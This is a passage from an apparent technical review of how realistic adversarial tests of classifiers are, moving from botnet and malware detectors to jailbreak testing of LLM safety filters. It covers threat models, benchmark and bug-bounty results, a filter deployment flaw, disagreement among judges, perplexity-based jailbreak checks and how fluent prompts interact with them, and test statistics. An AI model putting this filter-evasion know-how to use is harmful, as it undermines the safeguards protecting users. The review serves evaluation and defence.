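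| Classifier | Ordinary training | Unrealistic inputs added | Realistic inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet: Neris | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Text: film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text: news | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

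None of the botnet records that PGD generated satisfied the known constraints, but training on them protected the detectors completely from FENCE attacks. PGD training also takes less computation than FENCE training and reduced performance on ordinary traffic less. For Virut, a standard measure of how well the detector separates the two classes fell from 80.0 to 78.8 with PGD training and to 71.9 with FENCE training.

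FENCE may be too weak a test to justify much confidence in that 100%. It is a gradient attack, and in Simonetto and colleagues' experiments every gradient attack failed on botnet data that a genetic search could exploit. They also found that adversarial training with PGD raised VIME's accuracy on botnet traffic under their combined attack from 40.8% to 94.0%. This supports the finding that invalid records can be useful in training, although a longer search might still defeat the adversarially trained model, as it did the original.

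The malware results show that valid examples are not necessarily realistic enough to be useful for training. Only training on modified programs worked. One of the attacks that needed less computation produced feature vectors that all obeyed the researchers' rules, but training on them helped no more than training on vectors that broke the rules. Using 6,000 altered vectors instead of 1,500 made no difference either.

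For text, the comparison depends on classing TextFooler as realistic, which is doubtful. Dyrmishi and colleagues do so because they believe synonym swaps meet the four constraints of Morris and colleagues. But the judges used by Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler did not preserve meaning well enough. A proofreading tool eliminated 87.4% of the successful misspelled texts and only 7.3% of TextFooler's. That shows only that software corrects misspellings more easily than bad synonyms.

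Another, simpler explanation for the text results is that classifiers may learn to resist the type of change they trained on, whether or not it is realistic. Training on TextFooler's output also helped against PWWS, and both attacks swap whole words, while the unrealistic attack changes letters. Even the better training left classifiers wrong on more than half of TextFooler's texts.

### Direction and distance

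Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the different results by comparing where the attacks move an input. They measure direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two attacks move the input in exactly the same direction and 0 if their directions are perpendicular. They call their measure of distance "aggressiveness":

aggressiveness = distance from the original to the altered input ÷ distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified input of the class the attacker wants

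A value of 0.5 means that the attack moved the input half as far as that nearest example.

| Classifier | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attacks | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.88–0.97 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.09–0.54 |
| Text | 0.89–0.92 | 0.78–0.90 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.01–0.02 | 42.26 |

Malware stands out on both measures because the realistic attack, AIMED, moved programs in a different direction from the less realistic attacks and more than 2,000 times as far. Training on the less realistic inputs therefore didn't expose the classifier to the region where AIMED's inputs ended up. AIMED mostly changed features related to imported functions and byte frequencies. Two of the less realistic attacks changed only byte frequencies, while PGD made tiny changes to almost every feature.

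These measures do not explain why unrealistic inputs helped so much more with botnets than with text. The directions were about equally similar for both, and the distances matched better for text. For two of the three botnets, FENCE moved records about four times as far as PGD did, though Dyrmishi and colleagues describe these distances as similar.

The researchers offer further explanations for each case. Both botnet attacks changed the same feature most, the bytes sent through port 443, so a detector that learned to resist one would also resist the other. For text, TextFooler's outputs were more spread out in the classifier's internal representation than the misspelled texts, so training on the misspelled texts left some regions uncovered. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers came up with them after seeing results from only three applications. A proper test would be to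 predict the outcome for a new application.

### When training damages the detector

Adversarial training can also make a classifier much less accurate on unaltered records. In Simonetto and colleagues' experiments, it reduced STG's accuracy on unaltered rejected loans from 66.4% to 15.6%, and TabNet's from 67.4% to zero. After this training, TabNet also missed almost all botnet traffic. For the other three designs, accuracy on unaltered records changed by less than five percentage points.

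On web addresses, by contrast, the same training raised the share of phishing addresses that TabNet recognised under attack from 11.0% to 91.8%. The trained model also recognised 99.5% of unaltered phishing addresses. But these figures include only phishing addresses, so a model that called every address phishing would score 100% on both. Judging whether the training improved TabNet also requires the rate of false alarms on harmless addresses.

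Zeng and colleagues did include both classes in their scores. With repair and locked features, adversarial training raised the neural network's score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments and from 0.501 to 0.577 on simulated card payments. They also tried a simpler defence that pulls unusually high or low values back towards the normal range before they reach the model. It made no difference on loans and lowered the score on both kinds of payment. Such a defence can't correct an attack that keeps each value within its normal range.

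## Which constraints carry over to safety filters

Most of these constraints come from work on tabular data, network traffic and programs. No published study appears to apply the whole set to safety filters, which read messages. Researchers who test these filters, or the AI models behind them, have instead proposed separate rules for what an attacker may send and what counts as a success. The next table compares what each constraint excludes in the original fields and in safety filtering.

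| Requirement | Excluded in network traffic | Excluded in messages |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Records with columns that contradict each other | Almost nothing, apart from text the service won't accept |
| Realisable | Records that no packets could produce | Calculated vectors that match no text |
| Within reach | Changes to the victim's replies or the detector's records | Changes to the operator's instructions, the model or the filter |
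| Preserved purpose | A flood too slow to overload its target | Prompts that evade the filter but obtain nothing useful |
| Plausible | Traffic that would alarm an analyst | Disputed; one proposal excludes text very unlike real text |

Many of the tests below involve large language models, which generate text and are trained to refuse harmful requests. Some also have a separate safety filter. A "jailbreak" is an input that gets a harmful answer past either safeguard.

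### Almost any string is valid

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, define the set of possible inputs as

T* = T¹ ∪ T² ∪ T³ ∪ …

where T is the vocabulary and Tⁿ contains every sequence of n tokens. A vocabulary of three tokens would give 3 inputs of length one, 9 of length two and 27 of length three, and the definition admits all of them.

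Messages sent to a safety filter have no equivalent of protocol rules. The columns of a flow record summarise the same packets, so changing one column can make it contradict another. A message isn't a summary of other data, so changing one word doesn't make a total elsewhere wrong. Anyone can still send a message that says it contains five items but lists four.

Grammar and spelling follow regular patterns, but software doesn't enforce them as rules. A computer normally discards a packet with a malformed header, while a language model usually still responds to a misspelled question.

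Only the limits of the interface remain, such as a maximum length, a list of accepted character encodings or a required format. They differ between services, and an operator can change them. In the threat model of Boreiko and colleagues, for example, the attacker can't write the start of the model's reply, remove the operator's standing instructions or alter the template that marks who is speaking. Within these limits, the attacker can word their own message freely. If a service cleans up text before passing it to the filter, an alteration must also survive the cleaning, as in Pierazzi and colleagues' constraint on preprocessing.

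Realisability almost follows from validity, because anyone can type or paste a string. It still excludes the calculated vectors mentioned earlier that match no real word. It also excludes some token sequences in T*, because no typed text produces them. If a vocabulary contains the tokens "cat", "c" and "at", the software that splits text into tokens will normally turn the typed word "cat" into the single token "cat", so the model never receives "c" followed by "at".

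The closest published work to feasibility rules for text is probably *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025). It trains a text classifier against a simulated adversary whose altered items must each satisfy a condition gᵢ(Xᵢ) ≤ 0, where Xᵢ is the vector representing the altered item. The condition holds only if the item stays similar enough to the original. When several alterations serve the adversary equally well, the method assumes the adversary chooses the one that harms the classifier most. The similarity condition limits the amount of change, much as a norm does for images, but it doesn't specify which messages can exist. Because it applies to vectors, it also can't by itself guarantee that any message corresponds to the altered vector.

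### What the attacker controls

Unlike an attacker on a network, who controls only some of the packets, a person writing to a chatbot controls the whole message, so no part of it corresponds to the columns that Zaro held fixed. What the attacker can do depends instead on how many messages they can send, what they know about the system and what it reveals in response.

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published a test of this kind in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who submits a single text prompt and sees the response, but can't inspect the model's parameters, training data, filters or the operator's instructions.

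The benchmark sends each harmful request in its original form and in altered forms, with the same settings. The matched prompts are needed because models sometimes give unsafe answers to plain requests. The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe responses to original prompts − share of safe responses to altered prompts

Maple and colleagues used 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm, and reported results for 11 attacks on eight models. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the original prompts to 18.65% for the altered ones, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. Reporting only the attack success rate of 18.65% would leave out the unsafe responses to the original prompts.

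Figures for single categories are less precise. The lowest rate for original prompts, 1.56% for violent crime, corresponds to three unsafe responses out of 192.

The threat model excludes multi-turn conversations, images, models that use tools, attempts to extract the operator's instructions, and tampering with training or with the model itself. Real attackers can do some of these things. All eight models are open-weight, so an attacker could download a model's parameters and study it in detail before writing a prompt. The benchmark's attacker is more like a customer who can use one of these models only through a company's chat window.

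Even that customer can usually try again, like the attacker in the earlier example who sends 100 messages to a filter that rarely fails, so a single-prompt rate does not measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds. An attacker can also choose a method that works well, whereas the overall rate combines categories of attack whose average unsafe rates ranged from 12.0% to 35.7%.

The benchmark treats the system it tests as a black box, so the same method would work on a model with a separate filter. Anthropic tested such a system in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one filter that checks what the user writes and another that checks the model's answer as it appears. Of the 405 people invited to attack the system, an estimated 183 took an active part. The next table compares these attackers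 with those in the other two threat models.

| | MLCommons benchmark | Anthropic's bug bounty | N-gram threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | One prompt, with no earlier conversation | Whole conversations and repeated attempts | One prompt |
| Knowledge of the system | None of its internals | A description of its architecture | Full access to the model |
| Feedback | The response | The response, and usually one notice of which submitted answers had passed | The response and the model's internal calculations |

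During the bug bounty, a fault in the deployment let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the second filter had flagged an answer. Because of this, one participant at first seemed to have beaten the filters completely. Testing the classifier alone would have missed the fault, just as testing on stored flow records misses whatever happens between the host and the detector.

### Obtaining what the attacker wanted

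A prompt that passes a filter achieves little if the model then refuses, misinterprets the question or gives a useless answer. As with the slowed flood, a change that evades the classifier can also make the attack fail.

People who write public posts usually want to reach readers, so someone testing a filter on those posts can ask people whether they still understand the message as the sender intended. People who prompt a chatbot want an answer, so one way to check that a prompt still serves its purpose is to try it on a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues did this in an automated test, discarding prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model trained only to be helpful.

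They didn't filter the bug bounty's prompts in this way, and a random sample of those prompts suggests how much difference it can make:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model trained only to be helpful | About 16% |
| Model trained to refuse harmful requests | About 14% |
| The same model with the input filter | 2% |
| The same model with both filters | 0.5% |

Only 16% of the sampled prompts worked on the unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get past the filters. Some prompts may also have been exploratory. If the 0.5% of prompts that succeeded against both filters would all have worked on the unguarded model, the success rate among prompts that work without filters was about 3% (0.5 ÷ 16), six times the headline rate.

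The same question makes some of the MLCommons results hard to interpret. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to altered prompts than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether these models recognised the attacks, failed to understand the altered prompts, or answered in a form that the automated judge failed to read. A model that doesn't understand a prompt hasn't usefully resisted it, and a more capable model might understand it and comply.

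### Ten questions and two standards

Sharma and colleagues defined a successful attack as a "universal" jailbreak, one method that obtains detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a subject. They chose this demanding definition because they wanted to prevent people without expertise from using a model to carry out complex processes involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person can't easily check an answer, so the model has to be reliable, and they need more than one answer because the process has many steps. The answers also have to be detailed, since general background wouldn't help much.

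They gave participants ten questions and made a marking scheme from the main points in a model's answers without safeguards. A language model then scored each submitted answer against the scheme. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the unguarded model's answers.

Participants submitted 113 reports. When half the detail was enough, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all ten. When answers needed about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Combining each participant's reports raised that maximum to six.

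The choice of questions also matters. At half detail, participants answered the hardest question in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. A test of questions like the easiest one would have made the filters look much weaker.

Sharma and colleagues used six out of ten to build a rough model of a process with many independent steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and the researchers offer the model only as an illustration, but it shows why they didn't count one good answer as a successful attack.

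The half-detail count may be too high. The researchers found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the marking scheme. Some answers, for example, earned points just for being long, although they were much less useful than the unguarded model's answers. The scheme also did not reliably distinguish harmless background from actionable information, which could make scores too high or too low.

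These filters were also prototypes, and they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for normal use. A later version, which blocks information about chemical weapons, raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In the automated test, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to below 5%.

That automated test used a different definition of success from the bug bounty, so even the results within one paper are not directly comparable. Across the field, the definitions vary much more:

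| Test or evaluator | A response counts as a success for the attacker if |
|---|---|
| Early keyword matching | It contains none of the usual refusal phrases |
| MLCommons benchmark, most categories | It treats the harmful act as acceptable or routine, or gives help that someone could act on |
| Anthropic's bug bounty | It scores at least half as much as an unguarded model's average answer |
| Anthropic's automated test | It answers the original question, covers at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answers and includes at least two harmful topics |
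| JailMeter | It captures the harmful intent and answers the question completely |
| FJAR | It is relevant, sufficiently detailed and correct |

A cooperative but vague answer could therefore count as a successful attack under the MLCommons rule but not under the last two. Neither decision is a mistake. A company may not want its model to endorse violence even if the answer helps nobody commit it, but an attacker who needs instructions gains nothing from such an answer.

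Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, designed FJAR, the last evaluator in the table, to sort responses into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes. In one example, the model responded to a prompt about physical assault by writing about assault on the internet. A judge that checks only for harmful content would count this as a success, although the attacker didn't get an answer. In the researchers' own analysis, widely used judges based on GPT-4 overestimated attack success by an average of 27%.

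### How far the evaluators disagree

Tests produce too many responses for people to read, so researchers usually have software decide which attacks succeeded. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of these evaluators in September 2026:

- HarmBench is a classifier trained to recognise whether a response carries out a particular harmful behaviour.
- JailbreakBench asks a language model for one overall verdict.
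- JailbreakRadar asks whether the response is relevant, adds content of its own, and gives or offers any of the requested information.
- StrongReject first checks for a refusal and then scores how specific and convincing the answer is.
- JADES splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.
- JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the response and judges only those.

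Mu ran the evaluators on two sets of responses that people had already labelled, using the same language model for all those that need one. On the first set, of 400 responses, JADES agreed with people 92.3% of the time, StrongReject 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar did noticeably worse.

The second set contains 330 responses without explicit refusals, which are harder to judge. People had labelled 73 of them successes and 257 failures. The published percentages imply these counts for three of the evaluators:

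| Judge | Real successes found | Failures counted as successes | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 0 | 22.1% |
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongReject | 65 | 15 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 25.8% |

The reported success rates are fairly close, but only because each evaluator's errors partly cancel. JailbreakBench was wrong about 48 responses and JADES about 16. How much the errors cancel depends on the mix of successful and failed attacks, so evaluators can disagree most about the best filters. If a filter improved until every remaining response of this type was a failed attack, JailbreakBench would still report a success rate of about 12% (30 ÷ 257), and JADES about 4%.

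The human labels also use different definitions of success. In the first set, Mu counted partly successful answers as successes. The second set comes from *JailMeter*, in which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) required a complete answer. They reported 97.27% accuracy for their own evaluator on these 330 responses, but in Mu's comparison JailMeter scored below JADES's 95.2%. The two studies ran JailMeter under different conditions, and the language model used as the judge may explain the difference.

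Instructions to the judge can matter as much as the choice of model. Boreiko and colleagues had people label 2,000 responses and tested several judges on them. One language model missed 42% of the successful attacks with an existing benchmark's instructions, but only 6% with the researchers' own. The researchers' instructions also raised its false alarm rate from 3% to 10%.

The MLCommons judge called 37.9% of safe responses unsafe and 16.4% of unsafe responses safe when tested on responses labelled by people. At those rates, it would report at least 37.9% unsafe responses in any test, even one with no unsafe responses. The benchmark reported unsafe rates of 11.08% and 18.65%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses there, possibly because the benchmark contained more obvious refusals. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the benchmark's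 results. Maple and colleagues also warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

### Perplexity as a measure of plausibility

Text cannot be changed invisibly the way images can. Morris and colleagues point out that two different pieces of text are never completely indistinguishable, so a plausibility rule for text has to set some other limit. Boreiko and colleagues propose one based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. Perplexity is low for ordinary text and high for random strings.

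Their language model is very simple. It counts how often each token follows another in a large collection of real text. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, and the researchers use pairs, so N is 2. The estimated probability of a token, given the one before it, is

P(second | first) = occurrences of the pair ÷ occurrences of the first token

The perplexity of a phrase is the geometric mean of 1 ÷ P over its pairs. Take the phrase "open the door", with each word as one token. Suppose that "open" occurs 1,000 times in the collection and "the" follows it 200 times, while "the" occurs 50,000 times and "door" follows it 1,000 times. The two probabilities are 1/5 and 1/50, so the perplexity is

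√(5 × 50) ≈ 15.8

On average, the model's uncertainty about each next word is about the same as for a choice among 16 equally likely words. If the last word were "of", and "of" followed "the" only once in the collection, the second probability would be 1/50,000 and the perplexity would be √(5 × 50,000) = 500.

A pair that never occurs would have zero probability and infinite perplexity. To avoid this, the researchers add one to the count of every pair.

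They built the model from about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, computer code, academic papers and online discussions. To check a prompt, they move an eight-token window along it and compute the perplexity of the seven adjacent pairs inside. The prompt is admissible if the perplexity stays below 38,276. They chose this threshold so that 99.9% of set-aside real text would pass, and it also admitted 99.9% of prompts in a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

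The threshold allows an occasional odd phrase but excludes text that is strange throughout a short passage. Suppose ordinary pairs have a probability of one in 100 and very strange pairs one in a billion. A window of seven ordinary pairs has a perplexity of 100, and each strange pair that replaces an ordinary one multiplies this by ten. The window therefore passes with two strange pairs, at a perplexity of 10,000, but not with three, at 100,000.

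This condition is much weaker than requiring the text to look ordinary to a person. The model uses only neighbouring tokens, so a paragraph can pass even if it makes no sense as a whole. A plainly worded harmful request also passes, as it should, because the rule covers only the form of the text, and the safety filter checks the content.

Attacks generally succeeded somewhat less often under this limit, but the strongest attacks still worked against most of the models once the researchers had adapted those attacks to the limit.

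### The case against a fluency limit

A prompt that attacks a chatbot doesn't have to seem ordinary to a person, because often only the machine reads it. In the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, the input only has to carry the required content. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) make a related argument about text classifiers in general. They say that security research should start from what real attackers want, and criticise earlier work for developing impractical methods.

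A string of unrelated words also costs an attacker no more to send than an ordinary question, whereas a new payment card costs a fraudster money. If a filter fails on such strings and nothing else stops them, a test that excludes them will make the filter look safer than it is.

The limit is better justified where an operator checks fluency, because an attacker then has a practical reason to avoid strange text. NVIDIA, for example, offers perplexity checks in its software for protecting language models. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, one check flags unusually high perplexity at the beginning or end of a prompt. It caught 49 of 50 machine-generated attacks of the type it was designed for, and wrongly flagged 0.04% of other prompts.

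But the fluency limit in a test then has to match the check in use. NVIDIA computes perplexity with a neural language model, so its check may rate a prompt differently from the pair-counting model. Its other check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values. Long, fluent prompts get high values, so making a prompt more fluent to meet the limit also makes this check more likely to flag it. The check detected 31.19% of jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data and wrongly flagged 7.44% of other prompts.

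An operator who uses such a check can include it in the test and count any prompt it blocks as a failed attack, so the tester needs no separate rule about fluency. Including the check also covers cases a rule would miss. For example, NVIDIA's software lets requests through when it can't reach the detector, and the company advises operators to monitor for this. A separate rule is mainly useful for testing a model or filter apart from the rest of its defences.

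Boreiko and colleagues also defend their limit as a way to compare attacks fairly. Some published attacks produce gibberish and others readable sentences, and each paper tends to report the measures that suit its own method. An attack can then look better only because it was allowed to use stranger text. The word-swapping attacks that Morris and colleagues compared had the same problem. Using the same limit for every attack removes that advantage, whether or not real attackers would respect the limit.

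Counting pairs suits this purpose well because the measure doesn't depend on the model under attack, so the same prompts are admissible against every model. Anyone can also look up which pairs raised a prompt's score. If each model's own perplexity were the measure, a prompt could be admissible against one model and not another. Searching for admissible attacks would also take more computation, and a model could look robust just because the attacker ran out of resources and stopped the search early.

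The comparison is fair only for languages that the counts represent well. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests, their limit rejected these shares:

| Language | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| French | 37.7% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| English (original) | 0.3% |
| Chinese | 0.0% |

The rule would usually exclude a direct question in Finnish from the test, even though a Finnish speaker wouldn't find it strange. In the earlier terms, the rule is badly incomplete for Finnish. NVIDIA intends its checks only for English and warns that they raise many more false alarms on other languages and on computer code.

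Tightening the threshold causes a similar problem even in English. An operator who deploys a threshold that admits only 95% of real text blocks the other 5%. A tester who uses the same threshold for a service without such a check excludes those texts too, although an attacker could send any of them.

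## Possible inputs and typical inputs in safety testing

An input is possible if somebody could send it to the filter, and typical if people often do. A perplexity limit excludes possible text because it is atypical, whereas the rules for flow records mostly concern what is possible. Almost any message is possible, so people who ask for "realistic" test messages often mean typical ones.

The difference matters because attackers choose what they send. Take an invented filter that receives a million harmful messages of three kinds:

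| Kind of message | Number sent | Share the filter misses | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 950,000 | 1% | 9,500 |
| Slang | 49,900 | 10% | 4,990 |
| Oddly formatted | 100 | 100% | 100 |

The filter misses 1.46% of these messages, or 1.45% if the oddly formatted ones are excluded. An attacker who discovers the weakness can format every message that way and succeed every time, though a tester might leave such messages out because they barely change the overall miss rate. Their rarity may even help the attacker, because the filter's developers had few examples to learn from. If a fifth of harmful messages used this formatting, the filter would miss about 21% of all harmful messages.

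Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial input as any input that an adversary supplied, whether or not it has special properties. They also explain that typical attacks are hard to sample when the attacker adapts to the classifier, because there is no fixed mix of inputs to collect. If the attacker's method ignores the classifier, the mix is stable and the defender can collect it and train on it.

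### Estimating a rate and searching for a failure

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars face the same problem. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a simulated adversary that can choose any disturbance x, although each disturbance also has a probability p(x) of occurring in the real environment. They distinguish three tasks:

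| Task | What the tester looks for | Equivalent for a safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any x that makes the system fail | One harmful message that the filter misses |
| Most-likely failure analysis | The failing x with the highest p(x) | The missed message that people are most likely to send |
| Failure probability estimation | The probability of failure when x follows p(x) | The share of harmful messages that the filter misses in use |

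A safety filter's failure rate in use is an average over the messages it receives, so each kind of message counts in proportion to its frequency. A test therefore estimates that rate correctly only if its mix of messages matches the real one or the tester corrects for the difference. A representative mix still includes odd messages, as often as people send them.

To test whether a determined attacker can succeed, researchers can use any message that the attacker in the threat model could send, even if other people rarely send messages like it. The attacker chooses the message and needs only one that passes the filter and still serves their purpose, so finding one proves that the attack can work.

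Measuring false alarms also requires estimation, because the operator wants to know how often the filter blocks ordinary users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, uses separate test sets for random user traffic and attack prompts.

Problems arise when researchers search for failures and then report the result as a rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) accept that a search can serve as an "existence proof". But they argue that an attack success rate is an estimate, so it needs a stated distribution of attackers' goals, stated conditions and a definition of success.

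A study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one has been criticised for giving the two attacks unequal numbers of attempts. The older attack had one response per goal, while the new one could use the best of 392. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests, with no attack added, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. When they drew 50 responses to each request at a high randomness setting, at least one response was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. Other researchers had reported 31% for the same model with one response per request. The two studies used different judges, but most of the gap probably comes from the extra attempts. The 31% figure is closer to what a casual user would experience, while a persistent attacker could achieve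 a rate closer to 83%.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability of failure can also serve to find failures and identify the most likely, because the tester encounters failures along the way and can then compare them. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that searches that look only for failures tend to converge on a single one and leave the others unexplored.

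For language models, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small tests to predict rare failures. They estimated the probability pᵢ that each query i would produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. The chance of at least one harmful answer to n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones and colleagues used the ten riskiest queries in a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a larger set would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

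*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly calculates the chance that at least one future query will exceed a chosen level of risk. Both methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues model attackers who do not adapt. In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 harmful messages has about a 90% chance of containing no oddly formatted ones, in which case the test results would not indicate that odd formatting defeats the filter.

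### What a test with no failures shows

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three requirements for drawing conclusions about real use from a test:

- The test has enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance.
- Its inputs represent those the system will receive in use.
- Good results extend beyond the particular items in the test.

The requirement for enough trials can be worked out exactly. Suppose a system is either unsafe, with a failure rate of p₁, or acceptably safe, with a lower rate of p₀. A system with failure rate p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio for a test with no failures is therefore

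Λ = [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

If the ratio is 1, the result is equally likely for both systems, so the tester can't use it to tell which one they have. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly a clean result favours the safe system.

Kaur takes n = 520, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, with p₁ = 0.001 and p₀ = 0.0005. The unsafe system then has a 59.4% chance of passing every trial and the safe one a 77.1% chance, a ratio of 0.77. If a system passes every trial, a tester who initially thought it equally likely to be safe or unsafe would lower the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 44%.

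The same test is much more informative about common failures. If an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.073 and lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. If the safe rate is always half the unsafe rate, a tester needs 458 prompts without a failure to reach a ratio of 0.1 when the unsafe rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. A clean run of 520 also shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

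These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but benchmark prompts often come from the same templates. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones.

### Benchmark prompts and real queries

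More trials cannot correct for the wrong mix of inputs. A filter that worked perfectly in English and never in Tamil would pass an all-English test of any length, then fail on a service whose users write mostly in Tamil. Kaur argues more generally that a test with no failures sets no limit on failures in use unless something links the test inputs to the inputs the system receives in use.

Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, using the words and word pairs that the texts share and a neural network's representation of their meaning. Higher scores mean greater similarity.

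| Comparison | By shared words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were thus more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Kaur also measured distances between whole collections, which were 0.014 to 0.020 between the benchmarks and the real queries and 0.014 to 0.022 between the two benchmarks.

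Kaur concludes that the benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks. The similarity figures support the claim that the region is narrow, but the claim of redundancy is harder to reconcile with the distances, since the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from ordinary queries. A baseline, such as the distance between two random halves of one collection, would make these small distances easier to interpret.

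The comparison also covers only ordinary use. Kaur points out that deployed systems receive attacks too, and that a benchmark could be far from ordinary queries but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for checking this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Such a collection would still contain only past attacks, and probably mostly those that somebody noticed.

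Intrusion detection has a similar gap. According to *StealthCup* (2025), its standard datasets differ statistically from real traffic and lack attackers who adapt.

Checking whether results extend beyond the test items requires new items. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmful prompts from documented AI incidents. Five well-known models that had scored at least 93% on fixed safety tests gave safe responses to fewer than 70% of the new prompts. These lower scores do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use either, because the method favoured prompts that were difficult and on which models disagreed.

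### When safe and unsafe systems fail equally often

Deniz and colleagues favoured such prompts because they wanted to rank models. They score a prompt's ability to separate models as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that handle the prompt safely. The score is highest, at 0.25, when half the models succeed, and zero when all succeed or all fail.

Kaur applies similar reasoning to a single system. Let q₁ be the chance that an unsafe system fails a test, and q₀ the chance that a safe one does. The likelihood ratio is q₁ ÷ q₀ if the system fails and (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀) if it passes. When q₁ and q₀ are equal, both ratios are 1, so neither result helps the tester decide whether the system is safe.

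This holds even when the inputs are realistic. A tester could replay genuine attacks and learn nothing about which of two filters is safer if both miss 90% of them. By contrast, if 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones fail a procedure, a single pass gives a ratio of 0.11. A passive test with the rates in the earlier example, 0.1% and 0.05%, would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reach the same ratio.

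In an adaptive test, one trial is a whole campaign, because the prompts within it are not independent. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous result, has completed one trial. To estimate q₁, the tester also needs a reference system known to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

A test that every system fails can still be useful. If genuine attacks get past both filters and give attackers what they want, the test shows that the attacks work, and it may also be a reason to doubt that either filter is acceptably safe.

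### How practitioners judge realism

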